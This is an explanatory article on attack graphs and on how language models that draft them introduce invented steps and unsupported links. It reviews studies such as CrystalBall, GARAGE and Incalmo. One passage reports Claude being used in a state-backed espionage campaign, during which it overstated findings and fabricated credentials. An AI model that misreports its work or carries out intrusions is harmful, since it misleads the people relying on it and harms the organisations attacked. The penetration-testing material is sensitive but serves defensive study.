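# Language models as black-box components in security pipelines: invented attack steps and the validation of generated attack graphs

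## Attack graphs and the language model as a black box

An attack graph is a diagram, or an equivalent set of logical rules, that shows which of an intruder's actions make others possible. It starts with what the intruder can already do, often no more than send traffic from the internet, and leads to states the network's owner wants to prevent, such as an outsider holding administrator rights on a payroll server. A single route from start to goal is called an attack path. Security teams need the graph because a list of each machine's weaknesses doesn't show how they combine. Two flaws that look minor on separate machines can together allow a serious break-in, and a flaw that looks severe may be somewhere no intruder can reach.

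Large language models, the text-generating programs behind services such as ChatGPT, now draft these graphs from written descriptions of vulnerabilities and past intrusions. Some drafts contain invented steps or invalid connections between steps. Identifying these errors requires a definition of a correct graph, which people had more or less settled before language models arrived.

According to *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004), administrators use attack graphs to learn which attacks a system is open to and how many ways an intruder could reach a goal. They also use the graphs to decide what to fix, for instance by looking for the smallest set of actions to block so that an intruder can't reach the goal. Errors do the most harm at this stage, because a team that blocks a link that never existed has wasted its effort and left the network as open as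 before.

For years people drew attack graphs by hand. Scanning programs listed the known weaknesses of each host (each machine on the network), and an analyst combined the lists with information about which hosts could connect to which. Sheyner and Wing reproduce a graph drawn by a red team, a group that attacks systems to test them, at Sandia National Laboratories. It filled a whiteboard from floor to ceiling and wall to wall. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner, Haines and colleagues, 2002) put the practical limit for hand-drawn graphs at about a hundred nodes. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) called the manual work "tedious, error-prone, and impractical for large systems", so attack graphs contained mistakes before language models generated them.

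The same researchers automated the drawing of attack graphs with model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and picks out the forbidden ones. This was thorough but slow. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) describes one such experiment, in which the running time rose from five seconds to hours when the example network grew from four hosts to five and gained a few vulnerabilities. Lippmann and Ingols found no system that had analysed more than 20 hosts.

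### Facts, rules and derivation

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a method that needs less computation, and much of the later work builds on the tool it introduced. The tool separates facts about a particular network from general knowledge about attacks.

The particulars are facts. A scanner on each machine supplies the flaws and the running services, a firewall tool supplies the permitted connections, and administrators enter by hand who has an account where. Those that hold before the intruder has done anything are the initial facts. The general knowledge takes the form of rules, which experts write in Datalog, a small logic programming language. The first version of MulVAL had 24 of them. A rule looks like this:

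```
head :- condition 1, condition 2, ..., condition n.
```

The head is true if every condition in the body, the part after the `:-` sign, is true. For an attack step, the body contains the preconditions, which must be true before the step can happen, and the head contains the postcondition, the state that results from the step.

An imaginary network has a web server and a database. Its initial facts are that the internet can reach the web server, the web server has flaw A, and the database has flaw B.

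```
reach(internet, webServer).
flawA(webServer).
flawB(database).
```

There are two rules:

```
codeExecution(webServer) :- reach(internet, webServer), flawA(webServer).
administrator(database)  :- localAccount(database), flawB(database).
```

Under the first rule, an intruder who can reach the web server over the network and finds flaw A there can run code on it. Under the second, an intruder with a local account on the database who finds flaw B there gains administrator rights on it.

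The engine works forward from the initial facts. It looks for a rule whose whole body is among the known facts, adds the head of that rule as a new fact, and repeats until a pass adds nothing. On the first pass, both conditions of the first rule are met, so the engine adds `codeExecution(webServer)`. The second rule fails because `localAccount(database)` is missing, although flaw B is present. The next pass starts with four facts, but `localAccount(database)` is still missing, so the engine adds nothing and stops. A goal is reachable if the engine can derive it from the initial facts by the rules. Running code on the web server is therefore reachable, but having administrator rights on the database is not.

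The engine does not derive the administrator rights because no fact here connects the web server to the database, although web servers usually do connect to databases, and no rule turns control of the web server into an account on the database. If the team discovered that the web server can connect to the database and stores a password for an account there, they would add those facts and a rule for using a stored password. The engine would then derive the account, and from it the administrator rights. When the engine fails to derive a goal, the goal does not follow from the facts and rules it was given, but an intruder may still have a way in that nobody recorded.

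Ou and colleagues found much the same pattern on a real network that served seven hundred users. Their scanner found four vulnerabilities on a workstation. Three could be exploited only by someone who already had access to the machine, and only trusted users had that access. The fourth could be exploited remotely, and MulVAL derived a route from it to confidential files. The administrators patched the fourth and left the other three, because fixing those would have required a reboot and interrupted service. If they had only had a list of the four vulnerabilities, they would have had no good reason to treat them differently.

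The method is fast because it relies on the simplifying assumption that gaining one privilege never makes an intruder lose another. Facts only accumulate, so the engine does not need to track the order in which they were added. On 2005 hardware, it took about 16 seconds for a network of 2,000 hosts.

Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* that MulVAL draws its derivation as a graph in which rectangles stand for facts about the system, circles for the intruder's actions and diamonds for the privileges gained. In the two-machine network, arrows would run from "internet reaches web server" and "web server has flaw A" into a circle for the attack, and from that circle to a diamond for code execution. Each arrow into an action is a claim that the node at its tail supplies something the action needs.

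### Actions and plans in PDDL

Other researchers write attack steps in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, designed it for a competition between planning programs, to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they change. An action is a template with parameters, preconditions and effects. A plan is a sequence of actions, with the parameters filled in, that leads from a stated initial state to a stated goal. In their example, a dictionary and a briefcase containing a paycheck are at home, and the goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck still at home. The available actions are to put a thing in the briefcase, to take a thing out and to move the briefcase. One plan is to take out the paycheck, put in the dictionary and then move the briefcase. Moving the briefcase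 first would carry the paycheck to the office. Order matters because an effect in PDDL can make a fact false as well as true, whereas MulVAL never withdraws a fact.

*CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) reports that when this work models attacks, each action is one operation by the attacker, the target system, a user or the infrastructure. The two rules above would become two actions. Both would be correct PDDL, but a planner whose goal was administrator rights on the database would still find no plan, because nothing makes the second action applicable.

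### Why teams turned to language models

Writing the rules for an attack graph takes much more work than reasoning with them. Lippmann and Ingols cite an estimate that an analyst needs between ten minutes and several hours to work out the preconditions and postconditions of a single attack component, and in 2005 they suggested that programs might extract them from written descriptions.

Tayouri and colleagues surveyed 938 publications that mention MulVAL and found 38 that extended it. They compared all the published hand-written rules with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK distinguishes tactics, an attacker's short-term goals, from techniques, the means of achieving them. After some sixteen years of additions, the rules could express 42 of the 205 techniques, and none of those under reconnaissance or command and control (the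 intruder's communication with machines already taken over). Tayouri and colleagues concluded that MulVAL was not yet a reliable tool for assessing risk. The rule writers had, however, covered the popular techniques first, and the 42 account for 34 percent of the pairings of attacker group and technique in the catalogue.

More recent authors describe the same obstacle. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, write that connecting current scanners to MulVAL is often manual and hard to maintain. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence*, identify the supply of rules, rather than the engine, as the bottleneck.

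New knowledge about attacks is published as prose. Much of it comes in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records, which are numbered public records that each describe one known software vulnerability. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German trade report, states that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 CVEs for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

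Experts do not necessarily have to write twice as many rules now, because Ou and colleagues kept individual vulnerabilities out of MulVAL's rules so that a new one would require only new facts. Someone still has to put those facts into machine-readable form, and the database MulVAL relied on recorded little more than whether a flaw was usable locally or remotely and which of four broad kinds of harm it caused. Ou and colleagues wrote no rules for flaws that leak or alter data, because the database did not specify which data. A CVE record often contains more detail in a short, ordinary-language description, which names the product and version and usually indicates what an attacker needs and gains. But as Cui and colleagues point out, the description leaves the separate actions and their dependencies implicit.

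Threat reports, which are written accounts of real intrusions, are even harder to turn into rules. Security firms and agencies publish many of them, and collections of these reports are called cyber threat intelligence. Hou and colleagues observe that the conditions that made a step possible may be scattered over several paragraphs, become clear only from later context, or go unstated.

Language models can process CVE text directly. Earlier machine-learning methods could also extract properties from it, but only after a long training phase. Prapty, Kundu and Iyengar (2024) give this as their reason for using general-purpose models in *Using Retriever Augmented Large Language Models for Attack Graph Generation*. Their system, CrystalBall, prompts a model to chain CVEs when the postconditions of one match the preconditions of the next. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches relevant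 documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Other teams have a model write Datalog rules or PDDL actions, then use a Datalog engine or a planner to chain them.

Prapty and colleagues write that in their design the model "is used as a black box". A black-box component is one whose output the rest of the system uses without examining how it was produced. This differs from MulVAL, where anyone who doubts a derived fact can trace it back through the rule that produced it to the original scanner finding or administrator's entry. A graph taken directly from a language model has no such trail. Each arrow may rest on a sentence in the source, on general knowledge that happens to apply, or on nothing, and a reader can't tell which from the graph.

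### Wrong graphs and incomplete graphs

An invented step is a step, vulnerability, protocol or component that appears in a generated graph but not in the sources or the target system. It is a kind of hallucination, the usual term for language model output that reads well but has no basis. In a graph of the two-machine network, the intruder exploiting a "flaw C" on the database would be an invented step.

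An unsupported link is an edge between two steps where the first does not supply what the second needs, though both steps may be real. An example is an arrow from code execution on the web server to the use of flaw B on the database. Flaw B requires a local account, which running code on a different machine does not provide. Checking every name in the graph against the CVE catalogue or the scanner's output would not expose the error, because every name is real.

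Hou and colleagues give a formal test for the missing piece. Number the steps of a path in order, and write F₀ for the initial facts and Postₖ for the postconditions of step k. A precondition p of step j is unsupported if

p ∉ F₀ and p ∉ Post₁ ∪ Post₂ ∪ … ∪ Postⱼ₋₁

that is, if p was neither true at the start nor produced by any earlier step. In the example p is the local account on the database. It is not one of the three initial facts, and the only earlier step produces code execution on the web server. The test does not identify the cause. The link may be false, but it is also possible that someone forgot to record an initial fact, that the path skips a step, or that the same state appears under two different names.

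An attack graph is wrong if it contains an invented step or an unsupported link, and incomplete if it leaves out a possible attack. People often treat both failings as a lack of accuracy. Sheyner and Wing call a graph sound if every scenario in it is a true attack, and exhaustive if it misses none. A graph can do well on one measure and badly on the other. An empty graph is sound, for example, and a graph with an arrow between every two nodes misses very little. A reviewer can find errors by checking the support for each part of the graph, but finding omissions requires some independent idea of what the graph should contain.

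Stevanovic and Wachter had such an independent list when they tested their pipeline, in which MulVAL derives paths from scanner findings using rules that a language model helped to write. They ran it on 54 web-security exercises with known solutions, and MulVAL reached a goal in all of them. However, many of the graphs were badly incomplete. On average, the paths covered only 53.7 percent of the vulnerability types needed to solve the exercise, and in 24 cases they covered none. It is less clear how many graphs were wrong. An average of 83.9 percent of the paths involved none of the required vulnerability types, but Stevanovic and Wachter caution that such a path may be a workable attack that the exercise's designers did not have in mind.

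## How invented steps and unsupported links enter a generated graph

CrystalBall is a good system for seeing how these errors arise, because it has only a few stages and Prapty and colleagues published its prompts in full. A user enters either a threat report or the names of the products in the target system, and CrystalBall returns a graph.

### From product names to a graph

Before anyone asks for a graph, CrystalBall sends the description in each CVE record to a language model and asks for four properties: the product's name, the affected versions, the platform and the type of problem. The records have their own fields for most of these, though not for the platform, and the fields are often empty. The descriptions usually mention all four. The request leaves out preconditions and postconditions, so at the final stage the model has to identify them in the prose and match them up in a single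 answer.

A separate program then converts the product names, platforms and problem types into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. When a user names a product, CrystalBall computes an embedding u for the name and compares it with each stored embedding v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A CVE counts as relevant if the score exceeds 0.68 for either its product name or its platform. Prapty and colleagues compare these short properties instead of whole descriptions because longer descriptions scored lower. A threshold low enough to include relevant flaws with long descriptions would also have let in irrelevant ones.

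The prototype stores versions and problem types but does not search by them, so the prompt may include a flaw that the target's version no longer has. It may also include flaws in software that the target does not run, because a match on the platform is enough. The test system consisted of Oculus virtual-reality equipment, an NVIDIA Jetson board and a Raspberry Pi. Two of the eight descriptions in the published prompt concern piSignage and RaspAP, separate programs that a Raspberry Pi does not necessarily run.

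CrystalBall adds the relevant descriptions to the prompt one at a time until the next would take the total beyond 3,750 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The model never receives the remaining descriptions, even if the flaws they describe are serious. An instruction before the descriptions tells the model to create an attack graph as nodes and edges in JSON, a text format for data. The model may chain two vulnerabilities if the precondition of one "is similar to the post condition of another". It therefore produces the steps, their conditions and the links between them in a single answer, whereas MulVAL divides this work between scanners, human experts and an inference engine. For a threat report, CrystalBall skips retrieval and puts the text straight into the prompt.

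### Why similar is weaker than satisfied

In the two-machine network, the CVE description of flaw A would typically include the words "allows remote attackers to execute code", and that of flaw B "allows local users to gain privileges". Someone who can execute code on a machine is, for most purposes, a local user of that machine. The postcondition of flaw A is therefore similar to the precondition of flaw B, and a model that follows the instruction has good grounds for adding an edge:

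```
codeExecution(webServer)  -->  localAccount(database)
```

The edge is false because the two conditions concern different machines. A Datalog engine matches a fact to a condition only if they agree exactly, including on the machine's name. The CVE descriptions cannot show whether the conditions concern the same machine, because they describe products, not where this network's owner installed them. With the false edge, the graph shows a complete path from the internet to administrator rights on the database.

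Similarity is also symmetric, but one condition can satisfy another without the reverse being true. Administrator rights on a machine provide everything an ordinary account there would, but an ordinary account does not provide administrator rights. A similarity measure would give the pair the same score in either order. No similarity score marks the point at which an attack step becomes possible, and CrystalBall applies its threshold of 0.68 only to the names of products and platforms, not to conditions. Finally, the prompt allows a link when one precondition resembles something earlier, even if the step has other preconditions.

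Models appear to rely on wording when they search system logs for signs of an attack, a task related to generating attack graphs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) examines 19 false alarms shared by at least four models. In 18 of them, the models' stated reasoning relied heavily on the names of processes, scripts or tasks. A suspicious name is a reason to investigate further, but it does not establish what a program did.

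No later stage of CrystalBall would remove the false edge. The post-processor extracts the JSON from the model's answer, saves it and displays it as a graph. Prapty and colleagues repaired some answers that the token limit had cut off, but those were formatting errors, and a graph with a false edge is still valid JSON. For larger systems, they split the descriptions into batches and merged the resulting graphs, and they describe no check on the links in the merged graphs either.

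Their evaluation would probably have missed the edge too. They gave the same prompt to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, and compared pictures of the three graphs. They judged GPT-4's graph the best because it was detailed and chained vulnerabilities across devices. They had no reference graph and did not count wrong edges, and by their criteria a false edge between two devices would have counted in a graph's favour. They also assumed that every device could communicate with every other, which an attack graph normally has to establish. Their test on a threat report about attacks on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, had a firmer basis because the report describes two attack paths. Only GPT-4's graph represented them coherently. Prapty and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs may need further validation.

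### Where the errors enter

*Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026), a research plan with no results yet, proposes sorting hallucinations in security work into fabricated CVEs, incorrect severity ratings, fictional malware behaviour and inconsistent attack chains. The last category is too broad for attack graphs, because a chain can fail in several ways that arise at different points. The examples in this table extend the two-machine network.

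| Error | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated identifier or component | Writing the answer | The intruder exploits a "flaw C" that no catalogue lists |
| Generic detail not true of the target | Retrieval, or filling a gap in the source | The database accepts logins from the internet, because many databases do |
| Missing intermediate state | Dividing the source into steps | Control of the web server leads straight to a database account, with no mention of the stored password that made this possible |
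| State on the wrong machine | Deciding which machine a condition applies to | Code execution on the web server counts as an account on the database |
| Merged branches | Combining passages of the source | A break-in through the web server continues with the second half of a different break-in, which began with a stolen laptop |
| Impossible order | Arranging the steps | The intruder uses the stored password before reaching the server that holds it |

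Fabricated identifiers are the easiest inventions to recognise. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a system that drafts attack graphs for cars from retrieved documents. They found CVE numbers and protocol names that do not exist, and 76.9 percent of the 320 graphs contained at least one hallucinated element of any kind. A lookup in the CVE catalogue would expose an invented number unless it matched a real but unrelated flaw.

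Putting more material in the prompt does not reliably prevent fabrication. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) studies intrusion detection rules rather than attack graphs, but the errors are of the same kind. Some rules contained network addresses that were not in the prompt or CVEs unrelated to it. The share of rules with such errors rose from 2.81 to 12.91 percent when the prompt also contained demonstration exploits. The increase was concentrated in models that handle long inputs poorly.

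Correct retrieved text can still mislead a model. *AttackSeqBench* (2025), a set of questions about the order of events in real attacks, samples 100 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave with retrieved text. Of these, 59 contradicted the facts although the retrieved text was correct. In 32, the model relied on the retrieved text and neglected the attack sequence in the question. Irrelevant retrieval caused only 8.

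Wrong details are harder to find when they are generic, because they are true of many other systems. One of Pi and colleagues' test cases was a published remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee. They removed the incident from the system's documents and withheld the car's make and model, so that the models would have to reason from the car's architecture. In nine runs out of ten, GPT-5.2 began with ordinary web traffic, but the real attack used a different service. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash got the opening steps right in at least nine runs out of ten, so the error was avoidable. It lowered GPT-5.2's score sharply because the scoring voids every step after the first invalid one. GPT-5.2 averaged 83.9 points out of 100 for feasibility on a BMW and 40.6 on the Jeep.

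Some prompts encourage details of this kind. Cui and colleagues, whose system writes attack paths in PDDL, instruct the model to make reasonable assumptions from common security knowledge when a CVE description is incomplete. The same instructions rule out unsupported capabilities and steps, but the model has to decide which assumptions are reasonable and which are unsupported. A planner then checks the output for faulty syntax and goals that no plan can reach, and returns any errors for correction. A plausible but false assumption causes neither problem, so the planner does not detect it.

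The description in the prompt may be too general. In one case in *PoC-Gym* (2026), a study of automatically written test exploits, the prompt described a broad class of flaw instead of the specific one. The resulting program imitated behaviour typical of that class without reaching the vulnerable code, producing a false positive.

Intermediate states disappear when a model divides a narrative into steps that are too coarse. Hou and colleagues give an example from a threat report on XAgentOSX, malware for Apple computers. Their reference graph has separate states for the malware running on the victim's computer and the attacker controlling that computer remotely. The generated graph uses one general "session" state for both and makes it a precondition of almost every later step. The graph is consistent, but it omits the step between running the malware and controlling the computer, where a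 defender might have intervened.

Hou and colleagues also compared their staged pipeline with a single prompt. They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, the two models the pipeline runs on, the same vocabulary and output format and asked for the finished chain in one pass. On four threat reports, GPT-5.2 with the single prompt recovered 49.2 percent of the conditions in the reference, and 53.8 percent of the conditions it produced were correct. The staged pipeline recovered 90.8 percent, and 98.8 percent of the conditions it produced were correct. These figures somewhat overstate the errors because the scoring can reject a correct condition that appears under an unexpected name, but this applies to both methods and is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

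The false edge in the two-machine network is an example of assigning a state to the wrong machine. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case in *Incalmo*. PentestGPT, a system that suggests the next step in a penetration test (an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses), often proposed covering the attacker's tracks on the attacker's own computer. Removing traces is a real technique, but it is useful only on the victim's machines. Singer and colleagues' own system, Incalmo, failed on 3 of 40 test networks. They attribute this to the model's apparent failure to account for scans giving different results from different places in a network. *Beyond Automation* (2026), on language models in penetration testing, lists the related difficulty of keeping track of credentials and sessions across several systems.

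A generated graph can merge alternative routes described in its source into one. A threat report on Macma, another piece of malware for Apple computers, describes two independent infection routes. A disk image installs a 2019 version without exploiting any flaw, while the other route exploits two vulnerabilities to install a 2021 version. Hou and colleagues' pipeline made both vulnerabilities lead to the 2019 version and left out the 2021 version. The pipeline also joined steps from separate ransomware campaigns into single paths.

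A generated graph can put steps in an impossible order even when every step is real and the machines are correct. One question in *AttackSeqBench* is whether CosmicStrand, malware that hides in a computer's start-up firmware, would generate network traffic before redirecting a start-up driver to its own code. In the reference sequence, the redirection comes first. The model Qwen2.5-32B rejected the reversed order, but R1, a version of it trained to reason at length, accepted it. R1's written reasoning focuses on how natural network traffic would be after a download and misreads the words "only before".

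Models in this benchmark were much better at accepting true sequences than at rejecting false ones. Without any supporting text, GPT-4o answered 94.7 percent of the questions correctly when the right answer was yes, and 44.3 percent when it was no. With a summary of the rest of the attack, it scored 95.7 and 27.0 percent. The gap was smaller for OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, which scored 76.1 percent on yes questions and 63.0 percent on no questions without supporting text. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. They still show that a high score for recognising real attack sequences is no evidence that a model will notice a false one.

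Several of these errors also occur when models look for vulnerabilities in program code. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) classifies the mistakes models make in that task, including state changes applied to the wrong variable, omitted intermediate changes, operations in the wrong order and execution paths that do not exist. Finding vulnerabilities and generating attack graphs both require a model to track the state of each object at each step.

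### Comparing generated steps with a reference graph

Singer and colleagues analysed the failures of earlier systems before they designed Incalmo. They ran those systems on ten simulated networks and prepared a reference attack graph for each network by hand. The nodes are states the attacker can reach, and the edges are actions, which they broke down into individual commands. They recorded each command's name, parameters and output, and the machine it runs on.

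They classified a step as irrelevant if its command and machine matched nothing in the reference solution. They classified a remaining step as incorrectly implemented if it had wrong parameters or faulty syntax. They also searched the logs for valid routes they had not foreseen. This took so much work that they analyzed in detail only ExpertPromptShell, the best of the earlier systems, on the two networks where it had performed best. One imitates the network breached at the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and the other is a chain of 25 machines that hold credentials for one another.

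Across the models tested, between 47 and 90 percent of the steps were irrelevant, and between 6 and 41 percent were incorrectly implemented. The text gives the second range as a percentage of the relevant steps, but a caption gives it as a percentage of all steps, so it is unclear which is meant. If half of 100 steps were relevant, an error rate of 40 percent would mean 20 incorrect steps by the text's definition and 40 by the caption's.

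Neither range is a hallucination rate. The irrelevant steps include real actions that did not advance the attack, such as guessing passwords, and anyone exploring an unfamiliar network will take some of those. Incalmo began one successful attack by taking over a web server that was a dead end. Attempts to exploit services that were not exploitable are closer to unsupported links, because a precondition did not hold, but Singer and colleagues do not count them separately. An incorrectly implemented step may have been the right step to take at that point, with a mistake in the command.

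The earlier systems kept everything they had learned in the model's prompt, which grew with each command. In one run, the prompt reached 54,000 tokens after 108 commands, and a single command had added more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think such long prompts probably make it hard for a model to maintain a plan. Incalmo instead keeps a structured record of the network outside the model and computes possible attack paths from it. When Singer and colleagues removed the model's access to the record and the computed paths, Incalmo succeeded on one to five fewer of the ten networks, depending on the model.

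Prapty and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used GPT-4 to draw graphs. It produced a very general graph when given a full threat report on the compromise of the software company SolarWinds. One node and its children covered all the attackers' methods of evading detection. GPT-4 produced a much more detailed graph of those methods when given only the part of the report about evasion.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such errors in a real operation against about thirty organisations, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's model Claude for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. But Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported credentials that did not work and presented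 publicly available information as critical discoveries.

In an attack graph, a credential that does not work would be an overclaimed postcondition, meaning that the step may have taken place but produced less than the graph shows. Hou and colleagues' pipeline checks for this defect. Anthropic gives no counts, so "frequently" cannot be turned into a rate. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports criticism of the account as a whole and quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused the company of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The passage about fabricated results does not fit that accusation well, because it makes the model look less dangerous.

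According to Anthropic, the attackers had to validate everything Claude reported. An intruder finds out that a credential is false when they try to log in with it. A team that only reads a generated graph doesn't try to log in, so the false credential stays in the graph and later steps depend on it.

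## The view that a sourced draft plus expert review is enough

A team that does not test the steps of a generated attack graph can at least have an expert review it. Pi and colleagues designed GARAGE, their system for drafting attack graphs of cars, with this review in mind. The model writes a draft from retrieved documents, and a specialist corrects it before anyone relies on it.

Few people could draw such a graph unaided, because an attack that endangers a driver usually passes through several of the car's components, and tracing it takes knowledge of in-vehicle networks, operating systems and hardware. A model can supply some knowledge of each and may suggest ways in that a specialist in one of them would overlook. A draft from the most expensive model in the tests cost about nine cents. The expert can then check each step against the retrieved documents. Pi and colleagues consider these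 sources indispensable, because United Nations rules require carmakers to document their threat analysis, and a step without a source cannot serve as evidence in an audit.

People who hold this view do not expect the draft to be correct, and they rely on experts to decide whether an attack would work. A high error rate alone therefore does not refute the view. The view would be wrong if the sources did not help experts find the errors, or if finding them took as long as drawing the graph by hand.

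### How GARAGE produces a draft

GARAGE draws on 12,786 CVEs and 140 documents about security incidents. Pi and colleagues selected the CVEs by searching for software that Hyundai Mobis, Volkswagen and Kia list in their open-source licence notices. A language model extracts twelve types of item from the texts, such as components, protocols and vulnerabilities, and nine types of relation between them. It is instructed to copy names from the text and add nothing. GARAGE stores the items and relations in a knowledge graph, a database that can be searched by following connections. A second database holds texts that GARAGE searches by similarity of meaning.

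GARAGE drafts an attack graph from a description of the car's control units, external interfaces and internal networks. It retrieves the ten most relevant texts, then starts from the car's components in the knowledge graph and follows relations outwards for up to two steps. The model receives all of this in one prompt and writes the attack paths.

One rule in the prompt makes the expert's work harder. If the two databases disagree about whether a vulnerability is present, the model must assume that it is, unless a text about a fix names the car's make, model and year. This makes the draft less likely to miss an attack, but it also means that a flaw the manufacturer has already repaired can appear in the draft with a genuine source attached. Only someone who knows the car can tell whether it has the flaw, because the source proves only that the flaw existed somewhere.

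### Four attacks on cars

Pi and colleagues tested GARAGE on four published attacks. One reached a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network, and another entered a Nissan Leaf through Bluetooth. The attack on a Mercedes-Benz had two separate branches, and the one on a BMW i3 could start from several interfaces. Three experts reconstructed each attack as a reference graph. Pi and colleagues kept the target incident out of the databases in every test. Eight models each drafted ten graphs per car, 320 in all.

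Invented elements appeared in 76.9 percent of the graphs, with an average of about 2.3 in each affected graph. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, with inventions in 52.5 percent of its graphs, and Qwen3-Coder had the highest, at 95.0 percent. But models that invented less did not always produce more feasible attack paths. GPT-5.2 averaged 55.9 out of 100 for feasibility, behind Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 64.8 and close to Gemini 3.0 Flash at 56.3. Qwen3-Coder scored 48.3, the highest of the five open-weight models. An expert who deleted every invented element might therefore still be left with an attack path that does not work.

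The drafts were much better at the beginning and end of an attack than in the middle. The table shows how often each stage was rated valid or partly valid.

| Stage of the attack | Coverage (percent) |
|---|---|
| Initial access: getting into the car's systems | 95.0 |
| Execution: running the attacker's code | 15.0 |
| Persistence: keeping access after a restart | 60.0 |
| Privilege escalation: gaining further rights | 82.5 |
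| Command and control: communicating with the compromised part | 32.5 |
| Affecting the vehicle, for example its brakes | 98.8 |

Pi and colleagues explain that the ways into a car, and the networks that control its brakes and steering, follow common patterns. Running code on the car, however, depends on one manufacturer's software. The Nissan attack, for example, used a flaw in a library found only in that car's entertainment system, so documents about other cars would not mention it. Counting partly valid steps also makes some of the results look better than they are. No model produced a fully valid persistence step for the Jeep in any of its ten attempts.

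For the weak stages, the expert has to add missing steps as well as remove errors. Finding a missing step means taking the real software apart, which Pi and colleagues accept is still manual work. The stages that the drafts cover well are those that differ least from car to car, so they are probably also the easiest for an analyst to fill in.

Average feasibility was 66.4 for the BMW, 47.1 for the Mercedes, 39.2 for the Nissan and 33.9 for the Jeep. Part of the difference comes from how specific the reference graphs are. The BMW reference uses general terms such as "USB interface" and "central gateway", whereas the Nissan reference includes a particular CVE and library. Pi and colleagues support this explanation with a match rate, which is 88.8 percent for the BMW and below 40 percent for the Nissan and the Jeep. They calculate this rate from how closely the drafts matched the reference,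 so although they present it as a measure of how well the databases cover each attack, it is another measure of the models' success and can't independently explain that success.

### Two scores for one path

Pi and colleagues give each draft two scores. The feasibility score measures whether an attacker could follow the path, and the knowledge score measures how much of the real attack the draft contains, even if an attacker could not follow the path.

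Suppose the real attack on the two-machine network has five steps. The intruder reaches the web server, runs code on it, logs in to the database with a password stored there, uses flaw B to become administrator, and copies the payroll records. A draft gets everything right except step 3, where it has the intruder log in to the database directly from the internet, which the firewall blocks.

The largest part of the feasibility score is chain completeness. For a path of N steps it is

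60 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

where s is 1 for a valid step, 0.5 for a partly valid one and 0 for a broken one. Every step after the first broken one also counts as 0. Only steps 1 and 2 earn anything here, so the draft gets 2/5 of 60, which is 24. A further 30 points are available for the links between neighbouring steps. If only the first of the four links counts, that adds 7.5, for a total of 31.5. Impossible moves, such as crossing a security boundary without any means of doing so, can cost up to 20 points.

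Step identification is the largest part of the knowledge score, worth 50 points. Four of the five steps (1, 2, 4 and 5) match the reference, so the draft gets 40. Two of the four links do not involve step 3, and they earn 15 of another 30 points. The last 20 points are for precision and start at 10. If the draft stays there, its knowledge score is 65, about twice its feasibility score.

Neither number measures how much work the expert has to do. Correcting step 3 would repair the whole path, so a draft with a low feasibility score may need only one change. Chain completeness also depends on where the error falls. It would be 0 if the same single mistake were in step 1, and 48 if it were in step 5.

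Pi and colleagues use the gap between the knowledge and feasibility scores to measure how well a model turns known steps into a working sequence. The gap runs from 3.4 points for GPT-5.2 to 13.1 for GPT-OSS-120B. However, the two scales do not match. The published parts of the feasibility score add up to 90, not 100, and the knowledge score includes the 10 points for precision that each draft starts with. A draft with no correct steps would still have a gap of about 10 unless it lost points for inventions.

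Because an early error voids the rest of the path, many scores are either fairly high or close to zero. Pi and colleagues attribute this spread to the scoring and prefer to judge reliability by the margin of error on a model's average over 40 drafts, about 5.9 points. This measure helps someone choosing a model, but a reviewer usually has a single draft, and the average does not show whether that draft is good.

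### What the retrieved sources add

Pi and colleagues also ran the experiment without retrieval, leaving the models with only the description of the car and what they had learned in training. Average feasibility was 47.8, compared with 46.6 for the full system, and the knowledge scores were 54.9 and 54.5, respectively. Using only one of the two databases made no real difference either. For individual cars, removing retrieval lowered the Mercedes score from 47.1 to 41.6 and raised the BMW score from 66.4 to 70.6.

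They conclude that the quality and coverage of the databases matter more than the method of searching them. The result without retrieval does not support this, because models with no access to the databases did equally well. But the test was hard for retrieval because it excluded the most useful document in each case. A team whose databases covered an attack on the same car might benefit much more.

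Their main reply is that retrieval makes the draft traceable. An auditor may need a source for a step even if the model would have written the same step without one. This is a reasonable defence, but Pi and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how many steps the retrieved texts support. A model may not use the documents in its prompt, and if it writes much the same path without them, a source that agrees with a step may not have influenced it. Pi and colleagues also do not compare the number of invented elements with and without retrieval, so it is unknown whether the documents reduced that number.

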